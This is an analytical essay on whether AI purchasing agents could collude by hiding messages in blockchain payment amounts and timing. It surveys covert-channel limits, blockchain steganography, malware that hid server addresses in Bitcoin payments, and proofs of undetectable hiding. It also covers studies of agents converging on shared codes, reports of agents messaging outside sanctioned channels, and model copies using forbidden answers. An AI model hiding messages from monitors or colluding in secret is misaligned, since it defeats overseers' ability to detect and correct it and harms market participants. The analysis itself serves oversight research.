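The best-known official thresholds for covert channels come from the US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of 1985, a rulebook for computers that handled secrets at several classification levels. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, classed bandwidths above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, but recommended that systems be able to audit any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second.

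An agent that pays once a minute and uses both amount and timing could send about 15 bits a minute, or 0.25 bits per second. This rate is within the acceptable range but high enough to call for auditing. Reaching 100 bits per second through amounts alone would take ten payments a second at 10 bits each. All x402 payments on Base together averaged 5.7 a second over the 280 days that Ling and colleagues studied, so even if every payment had carried 10 bits, the total would have been below 60 bits per second.

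Some individual streams could in theory come close to that. The wallet that Bitquery found making about three payments a second used 183,820 different prices. If it had chosen freely among them and used each equally often, it could have sent 17.5 bits per payment, or about 51 bits per second. Software that hid data in the random number could exceed 100 bits per second with one payment every two seconds.

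Most agents that can choose only amounts and times would therefore pass the 1985 test or come close. But the test was written for systems that held classified files, where a faster leak generally does more damage. It is less suited to collusion, because colluding sellers may need to exchange very little. "Hold your price" takes one bit if both sides already know what the bit means, and a channel running at the acceptable limit of 1 bit per second could send that instruction 86,400 times a day.

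Moskowitz and Kang had a related objection to relying on capacity. Capacity measures how fast a channel can send very long messages, so it can be misleading about short ones. They imagined a channel that sends its first bit in one unit of time, its second in two, and its third in four, doubling each time. Its capacity is zero, but it sends four bits without error in the first 15 units of time.

The length of the message makes an enormous difference for payments. The table assumes 10 bits per payment and one payment a minute.

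| Message | Bits | Payments | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hold your price" | 1 | 1 | Up to a minute |
| One market out of 493 | 9 | 1 | Up to a minute |
| A wallet's 256-bit private key | 256 | 26 | 26 minutes |
| A one-megabyte customer database | 8 million | 800,000 | 1.5 years |
| A one-gigabyte file | 8 billion | 800 million | 1,500 years |

Even at three payments a second, the largest file, a gigabyte, would take about eight and a half years to send and require almost six times as many payments as Ling and colleagues counted on Base. At 30 cents each, the payments would total $240 million. Cooperating wallets could reuse most of that money, but the fees alone would come to about $800,000 at Coinbase's rate. An agent trying to steal a gigabyte would almost certainly look for another channel.

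So the first premise holds for coordination and short secrets, but not for large amounts of data. Even a slow series of payments can leak a private key, and whoever has the key can spend everything in the wallet.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed adding a "small message criterion" to capacity, which specifies how long a message a system may leak, in how much time and how accurately. For two sellers that update their prices every hour, a strict version might forbid even one bit an hour at 99% accuracy. This would be very difficult to enforce. One in ten payments fails for the agent that signals by buying or not buying, but if it tries three times and the failures are independent, there is only a one in a thousand chance that all three will fail. Fixing the price, payee and text of each payment would not stop this signal, because the agent would still decide whether to buy.

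## What research on hidden messages in blockchains has found

Public blockchains offer some evidence of whether anyone sends hidden messages through payments and whether an investigator would find them, which capacity figures can't show. Researchers have been designing hidden channels for these blockchains since 2018, and a few have searched the ledgers for messages. Nearly all of this work concerns people moving cryptocurrency, because it began years before AI agents had wallets.

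### Why ledgers attracted this research

Partala (2018) argues in *Provably Secure Covert Communication on Blockchain* that public blockchains provide what hidden messaging needs, a channel that both sides can reach and nobody can tamper with. Anyone can join without giving a name, and the receiver never has to contact the sender because everyone reads the same record. Once the network has accepted a payment, nobody can alter or remove it, so no authority can censor a message already on the ledger. A message hidden in a picture on an image board is less reliable because someone could edit or delete the picture.

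But a permanent record also helps investigators, who can return to old payments with better tools. *Rearranging Inv Message in the Bitcoin to Construct Covert Channels* (Liu, Chen and colleagues) lists the permanent record and the fee for each transaction among the drawbacks of earlier schemes.

### Where a message can sit

Giron, Martina and Custódio (2021), in *Steganographic Analysis of Blockchains*, sorted the published schemes by the part of a transaction that holds the message.

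Some schemes hide messages in transaction fields, such as the amount sent or a space for attached data. Giron and colleagues describe two channels from 2020 that use the amount of a payment on Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network after Bitcoin. Interest in amounts has continued, and *Efficient Blockchain-based Steganography via Backcalculating Generative Adversarial Network* (2025) cites a 2024 paper on amount-based communication.

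Some methods hide messages in cryptographic values, the random-looking numbers that make a ledger secure. A digital signature, for example, usually depends on a random number that the signer's software picks and nobody else checks. Addresses are also cryptographic values, because software computes them from the owner's public key.

A third approach hides the message in the order of the addresses and leaves every value unchanged. A Bitcoin transaction can pay several recipients, and their order usually makes no difference to the payment. Ten recipients can be listed in about 3.6 million orders.

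Partala's scheme hides one bit of an encrypted message in the last binary digit of each recipient address. The sender makes one payment in each block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain adds at regular intervals, and loses only the fees because the sender also owns the receiving addresses. In *Uncontrolled Randomness in Blockchains*, Alsalami and Zhang calculated that a 20-byte message would take more than 24 hours to send this way on Bitcoin, which adds a block roughly every ten minutes, and showed that signatures can carry far more data.

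| Carrier | Example | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction field | Bitcoin's standard space for attached data | 83 bytes per transaction |
| Cryptographic value | Last digit of an address, in Partala's scheme | 1 bit per block |
| Cryptographic value | Random numbers in signatures, in Alsalami and Zhang's scheme | Over 5 kilobytes in a transaction with ten inputs |
| Arrangement | Order of ten recipients | Up to 21.8 bits per transaction |

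The figure for signatures applies to ring signatures, which some privacy-focused currencies use to hide who in a group made a payment. Ring signatures contain many random numbers, which gives them much more room for hidden data than the simpler signatures used by Bitcoin and Ethereum. Alsalami and Zhang tested their method on two currencies with ring signatures, Monero and Bytecoin, and estimated that storing a gigabyte on Bytecoin would cost less than $3. At that price, even the largest leak in the earlier table would be affordable, but only for someone who controls the wallet software.

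Alsalami and Zhang warn that a developer could distribute a tampered wallet that leaks each user's private key through payments that look normal. They propose that the computers that add blocks randomise signatures again or replace them with a different kind of proof, which would erase anything hidden in the signatures.

Partala's scheme is slow, but it was the first hidden channel on a public blockchain to come with a security proof. In the proof, an adversary chooses the message and can read the whole ledger. The sender then either transmits that message or makes random payments, depending on a coin toss, and the adversary has to guess which. Partala showed that no efficient method can guess noticeably better than chance, as long as the encrypted text looks random.

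The proof holds only if every payment goes to a new address and the amounts follow the sender's usual pattern. Many people reuse addresses, and the proof does not apply when they do. Partala did not build the system and described it as a proof of concept for a simplified blockchain.

*Covert Communication in Blockchain*, a 2025 survey by Wei, Liu and colleagues, still lists limited capacity and the trade-off between efficiency and secrecy as open problems. It also covers how a receiver finds the transactions that carry a message. A fixed address makes this easy, but it also means an investigator only has to watch one address.

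### A search of Bitcoin and Ethereum

Giron and colleagues looked for hidden messages on both networks. They examined 253 GiB of Bitcoin data, covering 625,941 blocks up to April 2020, and 107 GiB of Ethereum data, covering six million blocks, or about half of that ledger in March 2021. (A GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte.)

They tested two carriers: the last binary digit of each address, which Partala's scheme uses, and the block nonce, a number that miners vary as they compete to add a block. This nonce is different from the one in an x402 payment order, which the buyer's software generates.

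For the addresses, they strung the digits together and compared them with the digits of artificial addresses that contained no messages. They used three measures:

- Entropy, which is close to 8 bits per byte for random data.
- The average value of the bytes, which should be about 127.5.
- The monobit test, which checks whether a sample has roughly as many ones as zeros.

They then ran Scalpel, a forensic program that searches raw data for the byte sequences that mark the start of common file types. If someone had hidden an unencrypted picture or document one digit at a time, Scalpel might have recovered it.

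Many samples looked far from random. In one six-month slice of Bitcoin, between 28% and 100% of samples failed the monobit test, depending on the type of address, compared with about 0.01% of the artificial samples. Address reuse explains this without hidden messages, because each reuse repeats the same digit. One slice of Ethereum contained 96 ones in a row, all from a single address. Bitcoin's block nonces also showed patterns, which Giron and colleagues think may come from the way groups of miners divide up their work.

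The program Scalpel reported several files, including apparent software packages in the Bitcoin digits and video and Flash animations in the Ethereum digits. All were false positives, even though the team had already switched off some file types that produced too many. Chance alone would produce some. For example, the marker for one type of Flash file is just the three letters FWS, and any given three-byte sequence should appear about twice in 34.5 MiB of random data, the amount extracted from Ethereum.

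A hidden message would normally be spread over one sender's payments, but reading a ledger in order mixes the payments of unrelated people. So the team also grouped Bitcoin addresses into clusters that probably had the same owner. They put addresses that jointly funded a payment in the same cluster, because the same person or company usually controls them all. The first 28 GiB of the ledger produced 98 million clusters. None failed the monobit test, and Scalpel found no files in them.

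Giron and colleagues found that the largest cluster of addresses had room for 360 KiB of hidden data, but they saw no sign that anyone had used it. At one bit per address, that capacity requires almost three million addresses, which suggests the cluster belongs to an exchange or another large service rather than a person.

The researchers found no concrete evidence of hidden messages on either network. This result is weaker than the size of the search suggests. They did not test transaction amounts, the most important carrier for agent payments. They also acknowledge that their tests cannot detect encrypted messages, because good encryption looks random. Partala's scheme requires encryption, so the search would have missed anyone who used it correctly. It would also have missed schemes that rearrange addresses, since these leave each address unchanged.

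The cluster analysis also used less data than its 98 million clusters suggest. The extracted digits totaled 1.45 MiB, or about one digit for every eight clusters, so most clusters can't have contributed anything. The study included no planted messages, so its detection rate is unknown. At most, it suggests that careless use of one carrier is uncommon, and it provides little evidence about anyone who hid messages carefully.

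### Messages in plain view

Similar tools find a lot of content that nobody tried to hide. Bitcoin's first block contains a newspaper headline from January 2009, and Giron and colleagues mention a photograph of Nelson Mandela among the files that people have since added to the blockchain. They also describe a transaction in which WikiLeaks members chose five recipient addresses whose opening letters, readable by anyone who looked, spelled out that the members were fine and that a post on the forum 8chan was fake.

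Ethereum has more room for embedded data, and according to *Opening Pandora's Box*, people have used it more than Bitcoin or Monero to store media files. *Detection and Analysis of Sensitive and Illegal Content on the Ethereum Blockchain* (Feng, 2025) searched the data field of Ethereum transactions up to August 2021 for file markers and readable text. It recovered 175 files, 296 images and 91,206 pieces of text, mostly in English or Chinese. Much of the text advertised new digital tokens, but some contained New Year wishes, delivery records and accusations of fraud. More than three-quarters of the addresses that embedded data did so only once.

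Some people had split a file across several transactions. Feng's program searched the same sender's payments from the next 24 hours and tried to join the pieces. It restored six of the ten images split this way. Splitting a message therefore offers little protection if the pieces are recognisable and come from the same address.

Of 72 compressed archives, 30 were encrypted. These files were easy to find, but Feng could not tell what was in them. Feng raises criminal planning as one possibility, but people may also have stored them to prove when a document existed or to get around censorship.

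Feng also traced the money behind one sender, who posted personal details of 29 Chinese officials in October 2020. The trail led to an address that belonged to a cryptocurrency exchange and had reportedly handled funds stolen from another exchange. Feng suspected that hackers had paid for the posts. This inference is weak because an exchange sends money to many unrelated customers, as does a company that funds agent wallets.

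### How hidden uses came to light

Investigators have been better at detecting hidden channels when they knew how the channels worked. *Blockchain-Based Covert Communication* (2024) describes an attack on MTMM, a leading scheme published the year before. MTMM hides data in the messages that Bitcoin's computers send each other. These messages leave no permanent record on the ledger, but MTMM's traffic had a distinctive pattern, and a test based on that pattern detected it accurately. The same paper proposes a replacement with about 3.7 times the capacity and reports experiments in which it went undetected. MTMM presumably looked safe to its designers too, so passing its inventors' own tests is poor evidence that a scheme would pass an outsider's.

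Criminals have used hidden channels on blockchains for years. Malware often receives commands from a server, which defenders try to seize or block. If they succeed, the operators need a way to tell thousands of infected machines where the new server is. A payment on a public blockchain can carry the new server's address, because any machine can read the payment and defenders can't delete it.

In September 2019, researchers at the security company Check Point found that a new version of a banking malware program was getting server addresses from the Bitcoin blockchain. Eisenkraft and Olshtein (2019), in *Pony's C&C servers hidden inside the Bitcoin blockchain*, worked out the method by analysing the malware. The operators encoded the addresses in payment amounts, so a casual observer of the ledger would have seen only small transfers. Taniguchi and Doerr (2021), in *How Did the Adversaries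 Abusing Bitcoin Blockchain Evade Our Takeover*, watched the operators for 12 months. The network sometimes recorded their payments in the wrong order, which gave infected machines a wrong address. Paying higher fees gave the operators more control over the order, but fees rose sharply during 2020, and they began working at night, when fees were lower.

The malware's design also mistakenly accepted any payment into a particular wallet as genuine. In August 2020 the researchers sent payments of their own and redirected the infected machines to a harmless server. They did this three times, keeping the malware offline for 17 days in total and preventing an estimated $2 million in damage. The operators had fixed the mistake by September, but the researchers could still follow them on the public ledger until the operators stopped using Bitcoin, which Taniguchi and Doerr attribute to its rising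 cost.

*Bitcoins, Blockchains, and Botnets* (Saias, 2021) reports a similar case, which the internet company Akamai found when malware attacked its honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract intruders. A group that hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency had stored a backup server address in the amounts of Bitcoin transactions. A single payment of about $0.0004 before fees could disrupt the signal, while restoring it would have cost the group about $16.50.

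Another malware family, Glupteba, put its server addresses in data attached to Bitcoin transactions. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Nozomi Networks analysed more than 1,500 samples of the malware, scanned the entire Bitcoin blockchain and traced Glupteba's use of the method back to at least 2019. Because the blockchain is a permanent record, once the researchers knew what to look for, they could recover messages that nobody had noticed when they were sent.

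The most recent case involves memo fields, which some agent payments also have. Glassworm, a malware campaign against software developers, stored server addresses in the memos of Solana payments, according to a researcher at the security company Aikido who examined the malware and is quoted in The Hacker News (2026). MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, reports that the operators disguised the details with Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) reports that the company, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation cut off the operators on 26 May 2026. They had to block four channels at once, because the operators could have used any remaining channel to rebuild the network.

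For a time, the payments whose amounts encoded addresses plausibly met all four conditions for a hidden message: the operators chose the amounts, the malware knew the code, it acted on what it read, and the payments attracted no attention. Each discovery began with researchers capturing the receiver, whose software had to include instructions for reading the signal, rather than with a statistical test of the ledger. The cases can't show how many other channels exist, because they don't include any whose receiver nobody has captured.

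### What carries over to AI agents

The permanent record would help anyone investigating agents that pay through x402. An investigator who learned a code in 2028 could use it to decode payments from 2026. But the ledger doesn't show text or the separate purchases in a batch, so someone would have had to save those at the time.

The malware contained explicit instructions that an analyst could read, but an AI agent's code may be harder to learn. If the agent followed a written rule, its deployer might find that rule in its prompt or saved notes. But an agent that picked up the code through training or repeated trade might leave no such text.

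Most published schemes also assume a user with more freedom than an agent normally has. In Partala's scheme, the sender creates a new address for every payment and chooses the amount. An x402 buyer usually has one wallet and sets neither the price nor the seller's address. Sellers have more control, but a new address for every sale would look odd in a market with so few distinct recipients. Only someone who wrote or altered the wallet software could hide messages in signatures, though that could include an agent that writes its own payment code.

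Slow transmission and high costs limited the early schemes, but they are less of an obstacle now. Feng puts Ethereum's interval between blocks at about 13 seconds. At one bit per block, a 20-byte message would take about 35 minutes on Ethereum, compared with more than a day on Bitcoin. High fees helped drive one malware group off Bitcoin, but x402 facilitators usually cover the network fees.

The search methods don't transfer easily to prices either. Giron and colleagues knew what honest addresses should look like, because software generates them to appear random. Prices have no such standard, so a monitor would first have to work out the honest pattern from ordinary trade, which differs between sellers and changes over time. Where prices hardly vary, as on Solana, the monitor may have an advantage, because a sender who needs many different amounts would stand out.

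These schemes also assume that the sender and receiver agreed on a code in advance. In Partala's scheme, they share a secret key before the first payment, and the malware operators controlled both the payments and the software that read them. Two purchasing agents from rival companies would have to get a shared code some other way.

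## When hidden messages cannot be told from honest payments

The second premise of the worry is that two agents with a shared code could hide messages in payments that look honest. How they might get that code is a separate problem. The searches of Bitcoin and Ethereum can't settle whether the premise is true, because they could have missed well-hidden messages. Cryptographers have instead tried to prove when no search could find such messages.

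### Measuring the difference

A monitor looking for hidden messages is in effect comparing two probability distributions: the honest pattern, and the pattern that payments follow when a sender is using the code. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin turned this comparison into a definition of security. He treated the monitor's task as a statistical test between two hypotheses, and measured how well a scheme hides its messages by the relative entropy between the two distributions:

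D = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x)]

Here p(x) is the share of honest payments that have feature x, such as a particular amount, and q(x) is the share of coded payments that have it. The sum runs over every possible x. The logarithm measures how strongly a single payment suggests a code. D is therefore the average evidence, in bits, that a coded payment gives the monitor.

D is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In that case any test flags coded payments exactly as often as honest ones, so the monitor can do no better than guessing. Observing more payments or using more computing power doesn't help. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, calls such a scheme perfectly secure.

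### An example with last digits

Suppose half of all honest amounts in a market end in 0, because sellers like round prices, and each of the other nine digits appears about 5.6% of the time. A careless sender that hides its message in the last digit and uses all ten digits equally often can send log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per payment.

| Last digit | Honest payments | Coded payments | Evidence for a code |
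|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | −2.32 bits |
| Each digit from 1 to 9 | 5.6% | 10% | +0.85 bits |

A payment ending in 0 counts as 2.32 bits of evidence against a code, and a payment ending in any other digit counts as 0.85 bits in favour. Coded payments end in 0 a tenth of the time, so D, the average evidence per coded payment, is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits.

Stein's lemma, a standard result in statistics, converts this into a rough number of payments. If the monitor fixes its chance of missing a code, its false-positive rate after n payments is about 2 to the power of −nD. With D at 0.53, it takes about 38 payments to bring false alarms down to one in a million. (Cachin put the honest distribution first in the formula, which gives 0.74 bits here. That version determines how fast misses fall when the monitor fixes its false-positive rate instead. Both versions are zero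 in exactly the same cases.)

The lemma describes long records and can be far off for short ones. *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing* (Lungu and Kontoyiannis, 2024) gives an example with 50 observations in which the lemma predicts one false alarm in a million, but the best possible test that misses no more than 1.6% of cases raises one in a thousand. For the last digits of payments, the lemma's rough answer happens to be close. A monitor that flags any run of 38 payments in which five or fewer end in zero would wrongly flag about two honest runs in a million and miss the code 17% of the time. With 61 payments and a limit of twelve zeros, false alarms fall below one in a million and misses below 1%.

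The careless code is therefore easy to catch, but not immediately. An agent that pays once a minute would send about 126 bits in those 38 minutes. It could send "hold your price" in a single payment. The monitor can infer almost nothing from one payment, because half of all honest amounts end in a digit other than 0.

### What perfect hiding costs

If the code reproduced the honest pattern exactly, final zeros included, D would be zero and even 38 million payments would not reveal it. The sender would pay for this in capacity, because it could no longer use every digit equally often. As with messages hidden in ordinary text, the most it could send is the entropy of the honest pattern:

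H = 0.5 × log₂ 2 + 0.5 × log₂ 18 ≈ 2.6 bits per payment

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that schemes with D equal to zero can come arbitrarily close to this limit, at least if each item depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones. The sender doesn't need to know the honest distribution in advance. In the example, a perfectly secret code has only about a fifth less capacity than the careless one.

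Hiding messages perfectly reduces capacity far more where prices hardly vary. Suppose a seller charges its list price 99 times in 100 and gives a small discount the other time. Two prices used equally often could carry 1 bit per payment, but this pattern has an entropy of only 0.08 bits per payment, so a hundred payments could hide about 8 bits instead of 100. The earlier ceilings for amounts and timing have the same weakness, since a 30-cent payment can hide 10 bits perfectly only if honest amounts already vary evenly over 1,000 values.

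A price that never changes has no entropy, so an agent can't hide a message in the amount it pays. Honest trade never produces any other amount, so paying one would make D infinite, and a single such payment would expose the sender. The agent would have to use some other choice, such as when to buy, which also follows a pattern in honest trade.

### A monitor with limited computing power

Cachin's definition protects against a monitor with unlimited computing power, which is more than most senders need. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) instead defines security through a game. The monitor first studies as many honest messages as it likes. It then gets a black box containing either the hiding scheme or a source of honest messages, and has to work out which. It knows how the scheme works and even chooses the secret messages, but it doesn't know the key that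 sender and receiver share. The scheme is secure if no monitor with limited time and a limited number of tries does noticeably better than chance. Partala's proof for blockchain payments has the same form.

Under this definition, the payments don't have to follow the honest pattern exactly, as long as nobody can detect the difference in a realistic amount of time. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that such schemes exist if one-way functions do. These are calculations that are easy to perform but impractical to reverse, and most modern cryptography relies on them. In a 2009 journal version of the paper, the three researchers also showed that secure hiding requires one-way functions. A monitor therefore can't expect to find a test that catches every scheme, unless most of cryptography fails too.

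The 2002 proof requires each block of messages to have more than 1 bit of minimum entropy, a measure of natural variation that depends only on the most likely outcome. If that outcome has probability p, the minimum entropy is log₂(1/p). In the example, half of the last digits are 0, so a single payment's last digit has exactly 1 bit and does not meet the requirement, but a block of two payments does.

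Minimum entropy also limits the capacity of general-purpose schemes that put a set number of bits into every block. Hopper and colleagues found that a warden can catch any such scheme that exceeds the block's minimum entropy, because there are so many possible messages that, for at least one of them, the most common honest block appears too rarely. In the example, this would limit such a scheme to 1 bit per payment. The 2.6-bit figure is an average over long records, for schemes that can send more at some times than at others. To catch these fixed-rate schemes, the warden also needs the power to choose the secret messages, which no real monitor of payments would have.

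### The square-root law

Perfect hiding may be impossible in complicated material. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) argues that neither the sender nor the monitor knows exactly how something like a digital photograph should look, so the sender will probably make small statistical mistakes, which the monitor can add up over a long record. The resulting square-root law holds that the amount a sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the amount of material.

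The last digits show where the square root comes from. Suppose the careless code appears in only one payment in ten, and the monitor can't tell which. Now 46% of amounts end in 0 instead of 50%, and D drops from 0.53 to 0.0046 bits. The sender has slowed down by a factor of 10 but has reduced the evidence per payment by a factor of about 115. For small deviations, D grows with the square of the deviation. If a share ε of n payments carries the code, the total evidence is about

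0.46 × ε² × n bits

The sender has to keep ε proportional to 1/√n for that total to stay constant as the record grows. The number of coded payments, ε × n, therefore grows in proportion to √n.

If the total is a tenth of a bit, no test's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by more than 19 percentage points. This allows about 47 coded payments in a record of 10,000, or 465 in a million, so a hundred times as much trade hides only ten times as much information. A million payments at one a minute would take almost two years, and the coded ones would carry about 1,550 bits. That is enough for several private keys or many price signals, but too little for stealing a database.

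*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested three real methods of hiding data in images against four detection methods, using messages and images of many sizes, and the results closely followed the square-root law.

*Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (2019) finds the same limit for a sender that adds data packets to someone else's network traffic. If honest packets arrive at random, averaging λ per second, then about λT arrive in T seconds, give or take about the square root of λT. A sender can hide roughly that many extra packets in the variation, but a watcher will very probably notice if it adds many more. If a wallet's payments also arrived at random, at about 10,000 a month, the monthly count would typically vary by about 100. A few extra payments would not stand out, but a thousand would.

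The square-root law doesn't cover every sender, however. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking such results with "a pinch of salt", because in some models the hidden message can grow in direct proportion to the material that carries it. Researchers disagree about which models are realistic. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) attributes one exception to the sender's ability to create the material itself. An agent that sets its own prices has this ability, whereas someone who hides data in a photograph usually has to alter an existing picture. If the agent can reproduce its own honest behaviour, the square-root law may not limit it at all.

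### Do payments meet the assumptions?

These proofs all require a sender that can imitate honest trade. Hopper and colleagues show that this requirement is unavoidable, because any secure hiding scheme contains a way to generate honest-looking messages. They also call it the weakest point of their own constructions. The proofs assume that the sender can repeatedly draw fresh honest examples from the same starting point, which a person may be unable to do.

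A language model is better suited to this, since software can run it many times from the same prompt to get a range of plausible next steps. But whether a payment looks honest depends on more than the agent's own habits. Costs, competitors' prices and discount software also affect the amount, and an agent that misjudges them could produce a price that is probable under its own model but looks odd to an experienced trader.

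The imitation also has to cover whole sequences. Hopper and colleagues give the example of network packets, which carry consecutive sequence numbers. A sender that used only odd numbers would look suspicious even though each number was normal by itself. Similarly, suppose sales in the last-digit market come once a minute and honest sellers keep each price for an hour. A code that picked a new digit for every payment could get the overall share of zeros exactly right and still be obvious, because the price would change every minute. To match the honest sellers, the sender could choose a new digit only once every sixty payments.

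The monitor has a similar problem, and it may be worse. The calculation that led to 38 payments assumes that the monitor knows exactly how often honest amounts end in 0. In a real market, some honest sellers will be unusual. One that charges by the exact amount of computing used, for example, may have last digits that are spread evenly. If just one honest seller in a thousand is like this, a test that catches the careless code 83% of the time will also flag that seller 83% of the time. The test's false-positive rate across all honest sellers will then be at least about 830 in a million, compared with two in a million when they all follow the same pattern. A longer record would not help, because the unusual seller's last digits have the same distribution as those of a seller using the code.

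This kind of uncertainty can also weaken the square-root limit. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* studies a setting in which a third party adds noise, so the watcher no longer knows what the background should look like and the sender can hide more than the limit would otherwise allow. Price changes that the monitor can't explain could similarly let an agent hide more in its payments. A monitor that knows a seller's costs and discount rules could detect hidden messages more easily, but if an agent had used a code since its first sale, the monitor would have no honest record of that agent's sales to compare against.

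Most of these proofs concern a monitor that only watches the messages. Hopper and colleagues also prove that a hidden message can survive a monitor that alters what the sender writes, as long as the changes stay within set limits. A monitor that could replace every message with an unrelated one would destroy the hidden content. Hiding a message doesn't conceal what the receiver does afterwards. NextWave's decision to stop bidding for Toledo would have been just as visible if Omnipoint had hidden its signal perfectly. An agent's reasoning or saved notes might also reveal a code, even if its payments matched the honest pattern exactly.

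The remaining assumption is that sender and receiver share a secret key before they start, as they do in the game that Hopper, Langford and von Ahn describe. Agents with the same deployer could easily get one, but two rivals' purchasing agents may never have had a chance to exchange one privately. *Public-Key Steganography*, a later paper that Hopper co-wrote, shows that agents without a prior secret can still hide messages from a monitor with realistic computing limits, given standard cryptographic assumptions. This is impossible against a monitor with unlimited computing power. For AI agents in particular, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) proved in *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange* that auditing transcripts alone cannot rule out hidden conversation.

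The second premise therefore holds in theory when payments vary enough naturally and the sender can imitate that variation well. It fails for the amount of a fixed-price payment. But even the proofs about strangers assume that both sides run matching procedures, one to hide the message and the other to recover it. A purchasing agent that followed such a procedure alone would gain nothing, because its rival would see only ordinary prices.

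## Whether AI agents can arrive at a shared code

According to *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024), two agents must both know which symbols they are using, how to encode a message in them, and how to decode it before one can send the other even a simple hidden message. Schemes that are harder to detect also require cryptographic keys.

The third premise of the worry is that agents can arrive at a shared code and act on it. Somebody could supply the code to both agents, the agents could agree on one, or each could settle on the same code without discussing it. The premise is easy to satisfy in the first case and hardest in the last.

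### Supplied codes

A deployer that runs both agents can write the code into their instructions, much as the malware operators wrote theirs into the software that read the Bitcoin payments. If the agents belong to rival companies, the companies would have to agree on the code between themselves, which would be an ordinary conspiracy between people using agents as a tool.

Early studies of language models mostly tested whether the models could use hidden codes at all, in text rather than payments. Motwani and colleagues found that the models of the time had limited ability to do so, but that GPT-4 was clearly better and skills were advancing quickly.

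They also explained why an agent might use a hidden code without any wish to deceive. Suppose an agent's score is J = g + h, where g measures how well it does its main job, such as earning a profit, and h measures how well it keeps to certain conditions, such as obeying the law. Colluding raises g, and getting caught lowers h. Secret collusion therefore scores higher than honest behaviour if nobody catches it, while open collusion scores lower whenever the penalty exceeds the gain. An agent trained to score highly could end up colluding in secret, but the incentive gives it no information about which code its partner will understand.

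Training might also give agents a shared code. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Mathew and colleagues (2025) examined whether hidden communication can emerge when training rewards a result that a hidden code would help to achieve. Older experiments, which Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) review in *For Your Eyes Only*, showed that agents trained together for a shared reward can develop their own stable languages, but these often fail with agents from other groups. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) notes that the gap between how well agents perform with their training partners and with strangers indicates how private their convention is.

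Rival companies wouldn't normally train their agents together. But they may well rent the same model, in which case their agents start with the same habits.

### Agreed codes

Agents that can exchange ordinary messages can use them to agree on a code, but anyone who reads the messages will see the agreement. A monitor would miss it only if the agents talked through a channel it did not read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The incident shows that agents can communicate in ways their developer did not intend, but it is not evidence of hidden codes in payments.

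### Conventions and focal points

The two purchasing agents from rival companies may have no way to talk directly. People often manage to coordinate without talking, and the philosopher David Lewis tried to explain how. He described a convention as a solution to a recurring coordination problem, in which several arrangements would suit everyone as long as they all adopt the same one. For example, driving on the right works no better than driving on the left, but nobody has a reason to switch while everyone else keeps right.

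The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's definition from 1969. A regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if:

- everyone follows it and expects the others to follow it;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes;
- everyone would rather that all follow it, provided that nearly all do;
- some other regularity could have done the same job.

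All of this must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

A payment code fits most of this definition. If 50 cents means "hold your price" and 51 cents means "cut it", the reverse would have worked just as well, and neither agent gains by changing the code alone. The condition about preferences fits rivals less well, since each might want to cut its own price while the other holds.

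Common knowledge is a demanding condition, and it is one of several that Lewis's critics have attacked. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe their language is the only possible one. If Burge is right, two agents could share a code without either representing it as a code. Motwani and colleagues point out that approximate common knowledge may be enough in practice.

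Lewis drew on the economist Thomas Schelling, who had noticed that people often solve these problems by choosing whatever stands out, which is called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they independently pick the same number from 1 to 100. Random picks would match one time in a hundred, but people do better because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100. Mannesmann's opening bid in the German spectrum auction relied on something similar, because the 10% rule made one way of splitting the licences stand out to both companies.

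### What copies of a model have in common

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models a set of questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked to match an unseen partner's answers, the models in the main comparison did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models were weak where the obvious answer depended on culture or on common sense about numbers, which makes it harder to converge on an amount of money. More reasoning did not help. One model, gpt-oss-120b, often produced long arguments and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as picking the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Models from the same family matched each other more often.

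Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, tested convergence among copies of a single model. The copies took a quiz whose answers were random numbers, and each had half of the answers in its notes. They could all edit a wiki with no search function or list of pages, so a copy could find another's answer only by guessing the page's exact title. The rules prohibited sharing answers, and nobody told the copies who else was playing. Averaged across five models, a copy found and used a forbidden answer in 17% of its chances when there were two copies and 56% when there were 128. The rate rose mainly because one matching page is enough and more copies make a match more likely.

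The copies met because they tend to choose the same words. Two copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B would pick the same title 64% of the time and two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B 30% of the time, but a Gemma copy and a Qwen copy would match only about 5% of the time. When Tan and colleagues also showed pairs of Gemma copies what others had already written, on a page from a 64-player game, the share that posted an answer rose from 20% to 63%. A public ledger could in principle supply such precedents, since every agent can see what the others have paid.

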